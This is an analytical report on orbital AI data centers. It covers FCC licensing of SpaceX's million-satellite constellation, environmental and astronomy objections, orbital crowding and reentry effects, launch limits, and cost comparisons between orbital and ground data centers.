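Starcloud filed five days after SpaceX and was still waiting almost ten months later. The satellite operator Viasat objected that Starcloud's plan would cause interference and safety risks. The American Astronomical Society, the main professional body for American astronomers, also filed comments (AAS, 2026). NASA said it was hard to tell whether the plan could work at full scale, and that Starcloud hadn't given enough information to calculate the risk of collisions.

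NASA had a similar complaint about Blue Origin, whose application included no plan for limiting debris. Blue Origin belongs to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. After Amazon asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application, SpaceX sent the FCC a copy of Amazon's arguments and suggested applying them to Blue Origin.

Later applicants may have a shorter wait. On July 22, the FCC (2026) voted to replace its satellite rules with what it calls a "licensing assembly line", a project it had started about 18 months earlier. This supports Feilden's claim on licenses, although Starcloud has yet to benefit. Over the same period, Congress worked on faster federal reviews for projects on the ground, while Loudoun County added public hearings.

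### Why there was no environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act can delay a data center on federal land by a year or two, but it has not yet delayed an orbital one. The FCC places satellite licenses in a category of actions that normally have no significant environmental effect. In 2025 it proposed excluding operations in space from the law altogether, arguing that their effects occur outside the US.

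DarkSky International and the two other groups filed their petition on July 8, 2026. They asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it had studied the combined effects of all the applications, including launches, reentries, debris and light pollution. They argued that reviewing each application separately would miss these combined effects. Their lawyers are from Earthjustice, the legal group that also represents the NAACP against xAI. Earthjustice attorney Jan Hasselman promised to sue the FCC if necessary, according to Space.com's *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism*.

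SpaceX had already answered most of this in March, when other critics made the same demand. It argued that the law excludes decisions whose effects are entirely outside the US, that nobody had shown the "extraordinary circumstances" needed for a review of a satellite license, and that the FAA already reviews launches. The FCC said in its November approval that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction.

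DarkSky International challenged the FCC's refusal to review the light pollution and atmospheric effects of second-generation Starlink satellites, but the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the FCC. That precedent favors the FCC, though the case concerned thousands of satellites. It is harder to argue that licensing a million would have no significant environmental effect.

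Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) explains how a new case might go. The same court once applied the act to an American research station that burned its food waste, reasoning that officials had made the decision in the US and that no other country had sovereignty in Antarctica, where the station was located. Opponents could make the same argument about orbital data centers. But later rulings have been more cautious about applying American laws abroad, and the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on environmental reviews also favors agencies.

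Opponents' best argument may be pollution from reentry. The Supreme Court accepted that a project's effects can include pollution that travels downwind. Particles from a satellite that burns up over the US might fit that description, and the effect would be at least partly within the country. According to the law firm, launch pollution is harder to attribute to the FCC because the FAA licenses launches separately.

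A lawsuit would probably not stop SpaceX before it had satellites ready to launch. But a court-ordered review could delay every American orbital data center at once, whereas a developer on the ground who loses a vote in one county can try another.

### Two hundred thousand reentries a year

The petitioners calculate that if each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million in orbit. The same number would reenter the atmosphere each year, about one every two and a half minutes. More satellites would burn up each month than the roughly 15,000 in orbit today.

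Satellites release aluminum oxide when they burn up on reentry, and the petitioners warn of damage to the ozone layer and the chemistry of the stratosphere. SpaceX cites two European Space Agency studies that found the effect of reentries negligible compared with other human activities, and a 2022 US government report that put rocket launches' effect on stratospheric ozone at much less than 0.1%. These findings provide little evidence about the effects of a million satellites, because the government report considered launches at the rate of the time and the FCC relied on the European studies when it approved a far smaller constellation.

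SpaceX acknowledges gaps in the science of reentry. It promises to start with far fewer satellites than the license allows, measure the effects and adjust before it expands. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with a deadline of 100,000 satellites by November 2035. *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies*, a July 2026 paper from Cambridge's business school, counts more than 1.7 million satellites across current FCC filings, including a plan for 50,000 orbiting mirrors. It concludes from research on astronomy and the atmosphere that unmanaged growth on this scale is incompatible with current environmental practice.

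### Satellites four kilometers apart

SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would occupy 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It calculated this by adding up the volumes of one-kilometer-wide tubes around each orbit. The calculation is correct, but the result is a poor measure of crowding because satellites move at about 7.5 kilometers a second and a failed one doesn't stay in its tube.

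The sample layout in the same document gives a better idea of the density.

| Altitude | Type of orbit | Satellites | Spacing along each orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | tilted 30° to the equator | 249,750 | about 130 km |
| 707–744 km | sun-synchronous | 244,882 | 4 km |
| 946–978 km | tilted 30° to the equator | 249,750 | about 140 km |
| 967–1,002 km | sun-synchronous | 253,858 | 4 km |

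The spacing is the length of each orbit divided by the number of satellites in it. In the sun-synchronous orbits, a satellite would pass any point about every half second, with other rings less than two kilometers above and below. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 meters long, about the length of a large airliner, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Satellites in the same ring travel at the same speed, so they would keep their distance as long as they all worked.

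Half of the satellites in this layout would not be in sun-synchronous orbits. Those in the tilted orbits would spend up to about a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, so they would need batteries or have to pause their work. Only about half of the constellation would therefore get the nearly constant sunlight that is used to argue for orbital data centers. The FCC has approved six combinations of altitude and tilt, and the final layout may differ.

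SpaceX points out that only one of its more than 10,000 Starlink satellites was inactive in orbit in March. That is good evidence that it can steer a large fleet. But most Starlink satellites fly low enough that air resistance pulls a dead one down within a few years. At 1,000 kilometers, a dead satellite can stay up for centuries. If one in a thousand Starmind satellites failed there and couldn't be steered, debris would build up with each new generation of satellites.

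NASA doubted that SpaceX's disposal plans would scale, and wrote that some of the promises on debris "cannot be considered viable". SpaceX barely explained in its application how many old satellites would burn up on reentry and how many would move to storage orbits above 2,000 kilometers. The FCC postponed its decision on whether the license will allow alternatives to reentry.

Satellites climbing to their orbits add to the traffic. A Starlink satellite takes 15 to 17 days to climb from its release altitude to an orbit above the International Space Station. If 200,000 Starmind satellites a year took as long, 8,000 to 9,000 would be climbing at any moment, nearly as many as there are Starlink satellites today. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX called this absurd because Starlink has never seriously restricted launch times. It also promised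 to share its satellites' positions and coordinate with other operators. It has done this well so far with Starlink, which is a hundredth the size of the planned Starmind constellation.

### Astronomers have nobody else to ask

The AAS said on November 25 that it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval, Smith reported. It objects partly because neither the FCC nor any other licensing agency considers optical astronomy when licensing satellites. Astronomers had raised similar concerns about Blue Origin's satellites, which they expected to be very large and to stay visible for longer at night because of their orbits.

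SpaceX says it is aiming for a brightness of magnitude 7, slightly too faint to see with the naked eye. Observatories and the US National Science Foundation support that target. The company is testing ways to shade its panels and turn them away from the ground. But the target is not a license condition, and it may be hard to meet with a satellite as long as an airliner. The radiators also give off infrared light that some telescopes can detect, and SpaceX admits there is no widely accepted limit for it.

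PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) found both skepticism and alarm among scientists. Their objections have so far had much less effect than those of residents on the ground. Opponents in Peculiar, Missouri, needed to persuade only one city council, while a thousand comments to the FCC failed to stop or shrink the largest constellation ever proposed. Consent is therefore a smaller obstacle in orbit for now, but opposition to orbital data centers is growing too. Almost nobody had heard of them when SpaceX applied, and the few satellites in orbit so far are too small to bother anyone.

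Orbital data centers still need some local consent, because rockets take off near people's homes. Launch noise, road closures and falling debris have caused disputes around SpaceX's base in South Texas, and a large increase in launches would affect residents there and in Florida.

### How many launches the government allows

The FAA licenses commercial launches and reentries. For a rocket as large as SpaceX's Starship, it also studies noise, wildlife, air traffic and other effects around the launch site, sometimes with NASA or the military. These studies set a yearly limit on launches from each site.

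In May 2025 the FAA raised the annual limit on Starship launches at Starbase, in South Texas, from 5 to 25. Reviews completed by early 2026 cleared up to 76 launches a year from one pad at Cape Canaveral and 44 from another at the neighboring Kennedy Space Center. The three limits add up to 145, which is 29 times the limit in early 2025. SpaceX still has to build the pads and meet the FAA's safety rules for each type of flight.

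Earthjustice's *Groups Demand FAA Reject Rule Waiving Environmental Requirements for Commercial Rocket Launches* describes the proposed rule and the groups' objections that rockets pollute the air, drop debris and disturb wildlife. If the FAA adopts the rule, federal environmental law will be a smaller obstacle to launches, although the groups would probably challenge the rule in court.

Permission to launch has grown much faster than the number of launches, so the limit of 145 launches isn't holding SpaceX back today. Starship made 11 test flights between its first launch in April 2023 and October 2025, five of them in 2025. Several ended with the loss of the spacecraft or its booster, and on the last two Starship released dummy satellites. A photograph in Neenan's report shows it returning from another test flight on November 14, 2026.

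The government's limit on launches would matter if SpaceX's plans worked. The company told the FCC that Starship could carry "millions of tons" to orbit each year. At 100 metric tons per flight, roughly what SpaceX has designed Starship to carry, one million tons would take 10,000 launches a year. That is about 27 a day and 69 times the number the government has cleared.

### From one satellite to one gigawatt

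Published figures for the computing power of one Starmind satellite range from 120 to 175 kilowatts. There may be no single correct figure, because SpaceX told the FCC that it would build several versions and that the design wasn't final. A gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 satellites at 120 kilowatts each, 6,700 at 150, or 5,700 at 175.

The choice has little effect on the number of launches, because a more powerful satellite is also heavier. Computing power per ton matters more:

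launches = computing power wanted / (power per ton × tons per launch)

In its application, SpaceX assumed 100 kilowatts of computing per metric ton. At that ratio, a 150-kilowatt satellite would weigh 1.5 tons. A Starship carrying 100 tons could launch about 67 of them, or 10 megawatts of computing, so a gigawatt would take 100 launches.

That weight has to cover the chips, solar panels, radiators, lasers, engines and any batteries. SpaceX hasn't yet flown a satellite that meets it. The table shows what happens if the satellites turn out heavier, assuming Starship carries 100 tons and the satellites fit inside.

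| Computing per metric ton | Weight of a 150 kW satellite | Launches for 1 gigawatt | Gigawatts from 145 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW (SpaceX's assumption) | 1.5 tons | 100 | 1.45 |
| 67 kW | 2.25 tons | 150 | 0.97 |
| 50 kW | 3 tons | 200 | 0.73 |
| 25 kW | 6 tons | 400 | 0.36 |

If SpaceX used all its currently permitted launches for data centers, it could add at most about 1.5 gigawatts a year. American developers brought nearly six gigawatts online on the ground in 2025. SpaceX also wants Starship for Starlink satellites and for NASA's Moon landings, each of which needs many flights to refuel the lander in orbit.

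Replacing old satellites would soon use up the same launches. If satellites last five years, maintaining each gigawatt in orbit takes about 20 launches a year. At 145 launches a year, the constellation would stop growing at about 7.25 gigawatts, because every launch would carry replacements. Longer-lasting satellites would raise that limit, but their chips would become outdated.

The FCC's deadlines require a far higher launch rate. SpaceX has to go from 500,000 satellites in November 2038 to a million in November 2040, or 250,000 more a year. At 67 per launch, that takes about 3,700 launches a year, or ten a day, not counting replacements. Missing the later deadlines would matter little to customers if SpaceX had a few tens of thousands of satellites working by then. Ten thousand would provide 1.5 gigawatts, enough for a very large data center on the ground.

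### Starcloud's place in line

Starcloud doesn't own a rocket. The 16 kilowatts of computing it has booked for 2027 are less than a millionth of its 20-gigawatt goal.

The full plan calls for 88,000 satellites averaging about 227 kilowatts each. If each weighed three tons, a Starship could carry 33, and the constellation would need nearly 2,700 launches. Starcloud says some of the $250 million it raised in August will go toward future launches, but it hadn't yet secured them, according to Dina. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which carries most of the world's satellites today, is due to retire in 2028, the year Starcloud hopes to launch its first 200-kilowatt satellite. Once Falcon 9 retires, Starcloud will need Starship or another company's rocket.

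Launch capacity is scarce for much the same reasons as grid capacity. A few suppliers control it and expanding it takes years, so an early place in line is valuable. But launch suppliers have a conflict of interest that utilities rarely have. SpaceX has permission for a million data center satellites, and Blue Origin, which also builds large rockets, has applied for 51,600. Both can sell launches to Starcloud, but each has a reason to launch its own satellites first.

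## Whether faster is worth the extra cost

Launch costs make orbital data centers more expensive than those on the ground, but advocates increasingly argue that how soon a data center can start running matters more than its price. Patrick Bowen of Neurophos told TechTarget that SpaceX doesn't have to be cheaper than the ground and "just needs to be faster."

Stated exactly, the argument compares two sums of money. A data center that opens sooner earns income while its rival is still waiting for power. If the profit on that income exceeds the extra cost of orbit, a developer should choose orbit even though it is more expensive:

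years saved × yearly profit from a gigawatt on the ground > extra cost of orbit

Paying more to get computing capacity sooner can make sense, and developers already do this when they choose on-site gas over cheaper grid power. The case for orbit depends on how much sooner it would provide capacity, how much more it would cost, and whether the work can run on a satellite.

### How much more orbit costs

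Google's researchers compared only launch and electricity. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, started from SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini, an internet satellite that weighs 575 kilograms. They estimated that its panels produce about 28 kilowatts and assumed that it lasts five years. The launch cost of one kilowatt for one year is then

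575 kg × launch price / (28 kW × 5 years)

At $3,600 per kilogram, the Falcon 9 price used in the paper, launch costs about $14,700 per kilowatt-year of power in orbit. At $200 per kilogram, it costs about $810. American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 for a kilowatt-year of electricity. TechTarget, which dates the paper to June 2026, presents the $14,700 as the cost of orbital power, but both launch figures leave out the cost of building the satellite, so even $810 is too low for the full cost.

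Andrew McCalip's open model covers more and puts the cost of one gigawatt over five years at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, a gap of $35.2 billion. TechTarget gives those totals as of July 20, 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *New calculator helps evaluate the economics of datacenters in space* had reported them by March, so the estimate is at least that old. Users can change 15 settings, including the launch price, the size of the satellites and how often processors fail. The ground total is smaller than the $25.6 billion that Forethought allows for computing hardware alone, so McCalip must have left out the chips, presumably because they cost about the same in both places. The model also assumes that engineers can solve the technical problems, which favors orbit.

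The most detailed estimate is also the least favorable to orbit. In the SemiAnalysis report *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) priced a cluster of 16 Nvidia processors drawing 30.5 kilowatts. Counting the computers, deploying it in orbit in 2026 would cost $4.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch, compared with $1.4 million on the ground. They spread the cost of the orbital infrastructure over five years and that of a ground building over 15, and assumed a cost of capital of 15% for orbit and 10.3% for the ground. For orbit, they also added 20% more processors because failed ones can't be repaired, and subtracted 5% of running time for radiation faults. On these assumptions, an hour of one processor's work would cost $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground. In their base case, the two costs become equal around 2040.

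Forethought estimates that one gigawatt of data center capacity on the ground, with a grid connection, costs $37.6 billion over five years, including chips. In orbit, the same capacity costs $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The last two figures also assume lighter equipment, so lower launch prices account for only part of the saving. Forethought expects orbital data centers to lose about 9% of their computing power each year to failures.

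The consultancy BCG estimates that, over 20 years, an orbital data center would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground today, and about 1.5 times as much in a decade. Bain & Company, another consultancy, estimates that a 100-megawatt constellation would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than a data center on the ground today, and that orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s.

| Estimate | What it compares | Orbit | Ground | Ratio |
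|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | launch against electricity, per kilowatt-year | $14,700 | $570–3,000 | 5–26 |
| McCalip | 1 GW for 5 years, without chips | $51.1 billion | $15.9 billion | 3.2 |
| Nishball and colleagues | one processor for one hour | $10.91 | $2.49 | 4.4 |
| Forethought, at $250 per kilogram | 1 GW for 5 years, with chips | $48.2 billion | $37.6 billion | 1.3 |
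| BCG | 1 MW for 20 years, with chips | $660–750 million | $230–300 million | 2.5–3 |
| Bain & Company | 100 MW, per kilowatt | not given | not given | 1.5 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different costs. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion of hardware to both of McCalip's totals gives $76.7 billion for orbit and $41.5 billion for the ground. The gap is still $35.2 billion, but orbit then costs 1.8 times as much as the ground instead of 3.2 times.

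Estimates of today's launch price also differ. Bain uses about $600 per kilogram, Forethought and BCG about $1,500, and Google's researchers $3,600. A launch company's own cost can be far below what it charges, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite profit margins of up to 75% at SpaceX. A figure near Bain's may therefore be reasonable for SpaceX launching its own satellites, while a customer such as Starcloud would pay more.

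The weight of the satellites matters just as much. The table shows the cost of launching one gigawatt of computing at two launch prices. The satellite weight for BCG is calculated from its estimate that launching a gigawatt would cost $30 billion, and the one for Nishball and colleagues from the launch cost of their small cluster.

| Whose satellite | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch bill at $1,500/kg | Launch bill at $250/kg |
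|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 10 | $15 billion | $2.5 billion |
| BCG | 20 | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Nishball and colleagues | about 33 | about $50 billion | about $8 billion |
| Turyshev | 34–59 | $51–89 billion | $8.5–15 billion |

SpaceX's figure is still an untested assumption. If Turyshev is right about the weight, launch alone at today's price would cost more than McCalip's total for the orbital system.

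### The launch price at which orbit breaks even

The break-even launch price depends on the electricity price that orbit has to match. By the Google formula, launching a kilowatt costs as much as the most expensive American electricity when the launch price is about $730 per kilogram, and as much as the cheapest when it is about $140. Neither figure includes the cost of building the satellite.

Turyshev's rule includes it:

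(launch + build cost per kg) × kg per kW + ground links + operations ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kW

If an orbital data center weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt and ground infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, building and launching the satellites can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the ground cost. At its public price, a Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that much.

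At Forethought's launch price of $250, power in orbit costs the same as power from an off-grid solar site. Launch has to fall to about $100 for the whole data center to cost the same as one on the ground. Bain's range is $50 to $100. The highest threshold, $500, comes from a McKinsey analysis of Starcloud's business model, which TechTarget reports was cited by the property consultancy JLL.

All of these depend on SpaceX's Starship. Forethought calculates that a Starship flight would cost about $228 per kilogram if SpaceX reused the booster ten times and threw away the upper stage, and about $93 if it reused both ten times. By May 2026 SpaceX had reflown a booster but never an upper stage. Customers would also pay more than SpaceX's own cost. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put that cost at up to $60 per kilogram with ten reuses, but a 75% margin would raise the price to as much as $240.

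They also projected the launch price from SpaceX's record, in which the price fell about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. Falcon Heavy's price was $1,800 per kilogram when SpaceX had launched about 400 tons in all. For the price to reach $200, that total must double almost ten times. That means launching another 370,000 tons, or about 1,800 Starships carrying 200 tons each. Over ten years, that is 180 flights a year, more than the 145 the government now permits. By this projection, a price of $200 by 2035 is possible, but only at a launch rate that SpaceX has never approached with Starship.

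### What an earlier gigawatt is worth

Suppose a developer can have one gigawatt in orbit several years sooner than on the ground, at an extra cost of $35.2 billion by McCalip's figures. Dividing the extra cost by the number of years saved gives the amount the developer must earn in each of those years to cover it.

| Years saved | Extra cost per earlier year | Income needed per earlier year, with all costs |
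|---|---|---|
| 2 | $17.6 billion | $25.9 billion |
| 3 | $11.7 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 4 | $8.8 billion | $17.1 billion |
| 5 | $7.0 billion | $15.3 billion |
| 6 | $5.9 billion | at least $15.3 billion |
| 7 | $5.0 billion | at least $15.3 billion |

Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing now brings in $12 billion to $13 billion a year. Compared with the middle column, that revenue looks high enough for orbit to pay for itself by saving three years.

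But that income is revenue, and an earlier year of operation also has costs. Chips that start work in 2028 instead of 2031 also wear out three years sooner. Forethought's $25.6 billion of hardware, used up over five years, costs $5.1 billion a year. McCalip's ground costs add $3.2 billion a year, which the gap doesn't include because it is only the extra cost of orbit over the ground. Subtracting both from $12.5 billion leaves a profit of about $4.2 billion. The right-hand column includes the same correction by adding these two costs, $8.3 billion in total, to the income needed.

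Nishball and colleagues reach a similar value by a different method. They calculate that getting 200 megawatts online six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million. Running 200 megawatts for six months is a tenth of a gigawatt-year, so a full gigawatt-year would be worth $4 billion to $5 billion.

At that value, orbit would have to save seven to nine years to recover $35.2 billion. But McCalip's total pays for only five years of satellites, so a developer facing a seven-year wait would have to buy a second set before the ground site opened, and pay the extra cost again. At today's income, no delay on the ground is long enough to justify orbit. For orbit to be worth the extra cost, a gigawatt would have to earn at least $15.3 billion a year, about 23% more than it does now, even if orbit saved five years or more.

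A much higher income would change the result. Jensen Huang's estimate of $10 billion in lost revenue per quarter implies $40 billion a year, enough to justify orbit even if it saved only two years. But Nishball and colleagues base their figure on what customers pay for computing under large contracts, and a company in a hurry has little reason to pay more for a gigawatt in orbit if it can rent one for $12.5 billion. They also estimate that a gigawatt in orbit would cost about $50 billion a year to own and run, which is more than the revenue Huang's estimate implies.

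The case for paying more for speed is stronger at lower launch prices. At $250 per kilogram, Forethought estimates that orbit would cost $10.6 billion more than a grid-connected site. If a gigawatt-year is worth $4 billion to $5 billion, saving a little over two years would cover the difference. Speed could therefore justify choosing orbit over a grid-connected site if launch costs somewhere between $100 and a few hundred dollars per kilogram. Orbit would still have to beat a ground site with solar panels and gas backup, which Forethought prices at $36.8 billion and which also avoids the wait for the grid.

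### Whether orbit could deliver the gigawatt in time

The example's biggest assumption is that someone could supply a gigawatt in orbit by the date in question. Space Daily points out that getting servers to a launch pad before a ground project has power would not by itself match a hyperscale data center. Using BCG's weight figure, a gigawatt of satellites would fill 200 Starships carrying 100 tons each. In the slower of Forethought's two scenarios, the first substantial orbital capacity, about 4 gigawatts, is launched during 2031.

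The time saved is the wait for a grid connection minus the wait for an orbital data center. A developer who asks for a grid connection in 2026 and waits seven years gets power in 2033. If an orbital data center is ready in 2031, it saves two years, and the income needed rises to about $26 billion. A developer who can open with on-site gas in two or three years would have a data center running before the satellites launched.

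The technology may not be ready by then either. In *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, Tomaswick (2026) describes a newer paper in which Turyshev finds that physical limits on using chips and sunlight in orbit are prohibitive in several ways, and that the technology to make full use of orbit is a long way off.

The example also assumes that the developer has a gigawatt of chips waiting for power. Nishball and colleagues argue that the shortage has moved from power to chips, because factories can't make enough advanced processors and memory to fill the data centers now under way. They think data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030, including sites that nobody has yet announced. If they are right about the shortage, a ground site could have used any processor launched into orbit, so launching it adds no computing to the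 world's total, and speed loses much of its value for as long as the shortage lasts. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Philip Johnston's prediction that chips will pile up in warehouses.

The example also leaves out interest, which would add more to the cost of an orbital data center than to that of one on the ground, because the orbital owner pays for almost everything before launch. It assumes that processors work as reliably in orbit as on the ground, though 3 to 6% of the processors in a ground cluster need work by a technician each year.

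### Which work could move to orbit

A shorter wait helps only with work that a satellite can do. Turyshev distinguishes three kinds of computing in orbit: processing data that spacecraft collect, computing inside a communications constellation that already has lasers and ground links to share, and general computing for people on Earth. Only the last competes with ground data centers, and Turyshev finds it viable only if launches and satellites are very cheap and the satellites last a long time, stay in steady use and exchange little data with the ground.

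Orbital computing is easiest to justify for processing satellite data. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, describes small onboard computers that could spot crop problems for farmers and threats for defense agencies. As with Starcloud's first customers, this demand doesn't depend on delays in building data centers on the ground.

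*When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) offers a method for choosing where a spacecraft's computing should run. The method rules out any location that fails a hard requirement, then scores the others on criteria such as cost, reliability and energy use. In one example with invented figures, a spacecraft needs to detect a cyberattack within 250 milliseconds. A ground data center would cost $0.40 but take 320 milliseconds, so it is ruled out. An orbital one would cost $1.60 and qualify, because it would take 180 milliseconds. In this example, orbit is worth four times the price because it responds faster, regardless of how long a ground data center takes to build.

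How well a satellite can serve users on Earth depends largely on how many bits a job sends to or from the ground for each joule of energy it uses. A text answer of 4 kilobytes that takes 1,000 joules to produce needs 32 bits per joule. Editing a one-gigabyte video with 10,000 joules needs 800,000 bits per joule for the upload alone. With these illustrative numbers, a modest link could keep a satellite busy answering questions, but a satellite editing video over the same link would spend most of its time waiting for uploads.

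Inference therefore suits satellites fairly well. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Van Berkel (2026) treats a 100-kilowatt satellite as equivalent to one rack of AI processors on the ground. If the whole model fits on one satellite, each satellite can answer requests with little need to communicate with the others. Radiation is manageable too. Google's researchers fired protons at one of the company's AI chips and estimated one undetected error per 3 million answers in orbit, which they consider acceptable for inference. They say the effect on training needs more study.

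How much inference could move is less certain. BCG expects work that can tolerate delays, such as translating documents or generating images in batches, to make up 40 to 45% of the AI data center market by 2030. BCG would keep interactive assistants on the ground because of the lag. That may be too strict for text, since a chatbot often takes seconds to finish an answer. Nishball and colleagues estimate that passing data between satellites adds 30 to 80 milliseconds of one-way delay.

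The work that is easiest to move to orbit can also most easily avoid a long grid queue on the ground. Work that fits on one satellite also fits in one rack, which needs only about 120 kilowatts, so an operator could spread it over many small sites where the grid has a little spare capacity. These sites cost more to run than a large campus, but they have no launch costs.

### Why training is so much harder

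Thousands of racks work together to train a large model. In the setup van Berkel analyzes, each rack holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different batch of text. After each step, the racks must average their results before any can continue, so a slow network leaves the processors idle.

Van Berkel compared how much data can pass between two halves of a network each second, for a ground data center of 8,000 racks and for 8,000 satellites. The satellites are linked by lasers like Starlink's, which carry 100 gigabits per second each. The ground network can carry 28,800 terabytes per second between its halves, compared with 2.25 for satellites arranged in a flat grid and 10 for satellites arranged in a cube.

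Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. At 10 terabytes per second, the network can support 5 billion billion calculations per second, while the same processors on the ground achieve about 2,000 billion billion. The cube of satellites would therefore train the model about 400 times more slowly. Van Berkel calls this calculation crude and roughly estimates that training costs would rise more than a hundredfold.

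Faster laser links could close much of the gap. In Google's design, 81 satellites would fly in a cluster two kilometers across, 100 to 200 meters from their neighbors, because a laser beam spreads out and weakens with distance. Their links would carry about 10 terabits per second, 100 times faster than Starlink's. By the same arithmetic, that would cut the slowdown from 400 times to about four, not counting the longer delays as data hops between satellites. In a laboratory test, Google's team has sent 0.8 terabits per second in one direction over a short distance. Van Berkel thinks even ten years is optimistic for cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit.

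Satellites are least able to replace large training campuses, which weakens the argument for speed where it would otherwise be strongest. These campuses need hundreds of megawatts on one site or a few closely linked ones, so they can't use small pockets of spare grid capacity.

### How much worse the ground would have to get

At today's launch price, McCalip's ground costs would have to more than triple, from $15.9 billion to $51.1 billion, to equal the cost of orbit. If electricity alone caused the increase, it would have to cost about $800 more per megawatt-hour for five years. Nishball and colleagues put the total cost of on-site power at $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour.

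They also sort ground capacity by construction cost, excluding computers. A site with a grid connection costs $12 million to $15 million per megawatt, a converted cryptocurrency mine $10 million to $15 million, and a site with its own power plant $15 million to $20 million. Once these sites run short, the industry would have to pay for new transformer factories and more trained workers, which would push the cost above $20 million. The equivalent infrastructure in orbit costs about $100 million per megawatt at 2026 prices and lasts a third as long.

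A longer wait alone wouldn't justify the extra cost, because the value of the years saved never matches the cost of replacing satellites. Income from computing would also have to rise by about 23% on McCalip's cost figures, or quadruple on those of Nishball and colleagues. A severe shortage could easily cause the 23% increase.

Ground developers would earn the higher income too. If a gigawatt brought in $15.3 billion a year, they could spend $51 billion over five years on power, buildings and everything else except chips, and still break even. That would pay for gas plants, large batteries or a site in another country. Orbit would become the better choice only if developers couldn't get a ground site at any price. For that to happen, the countries where they could build would have to nearly stop approving data centers, including those with on-site power.

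Nishball and colleagues modeled a milder version, which they call the Elon Musk scenario. In it, yearly additions of ground capacity peak in 2028 and then stay low for decades, while chip production keeps growing. Orbital data centers nearly match ground ones on cost by the early 2030s, but they also assumed much cheaper launches, radiators and solar panels.
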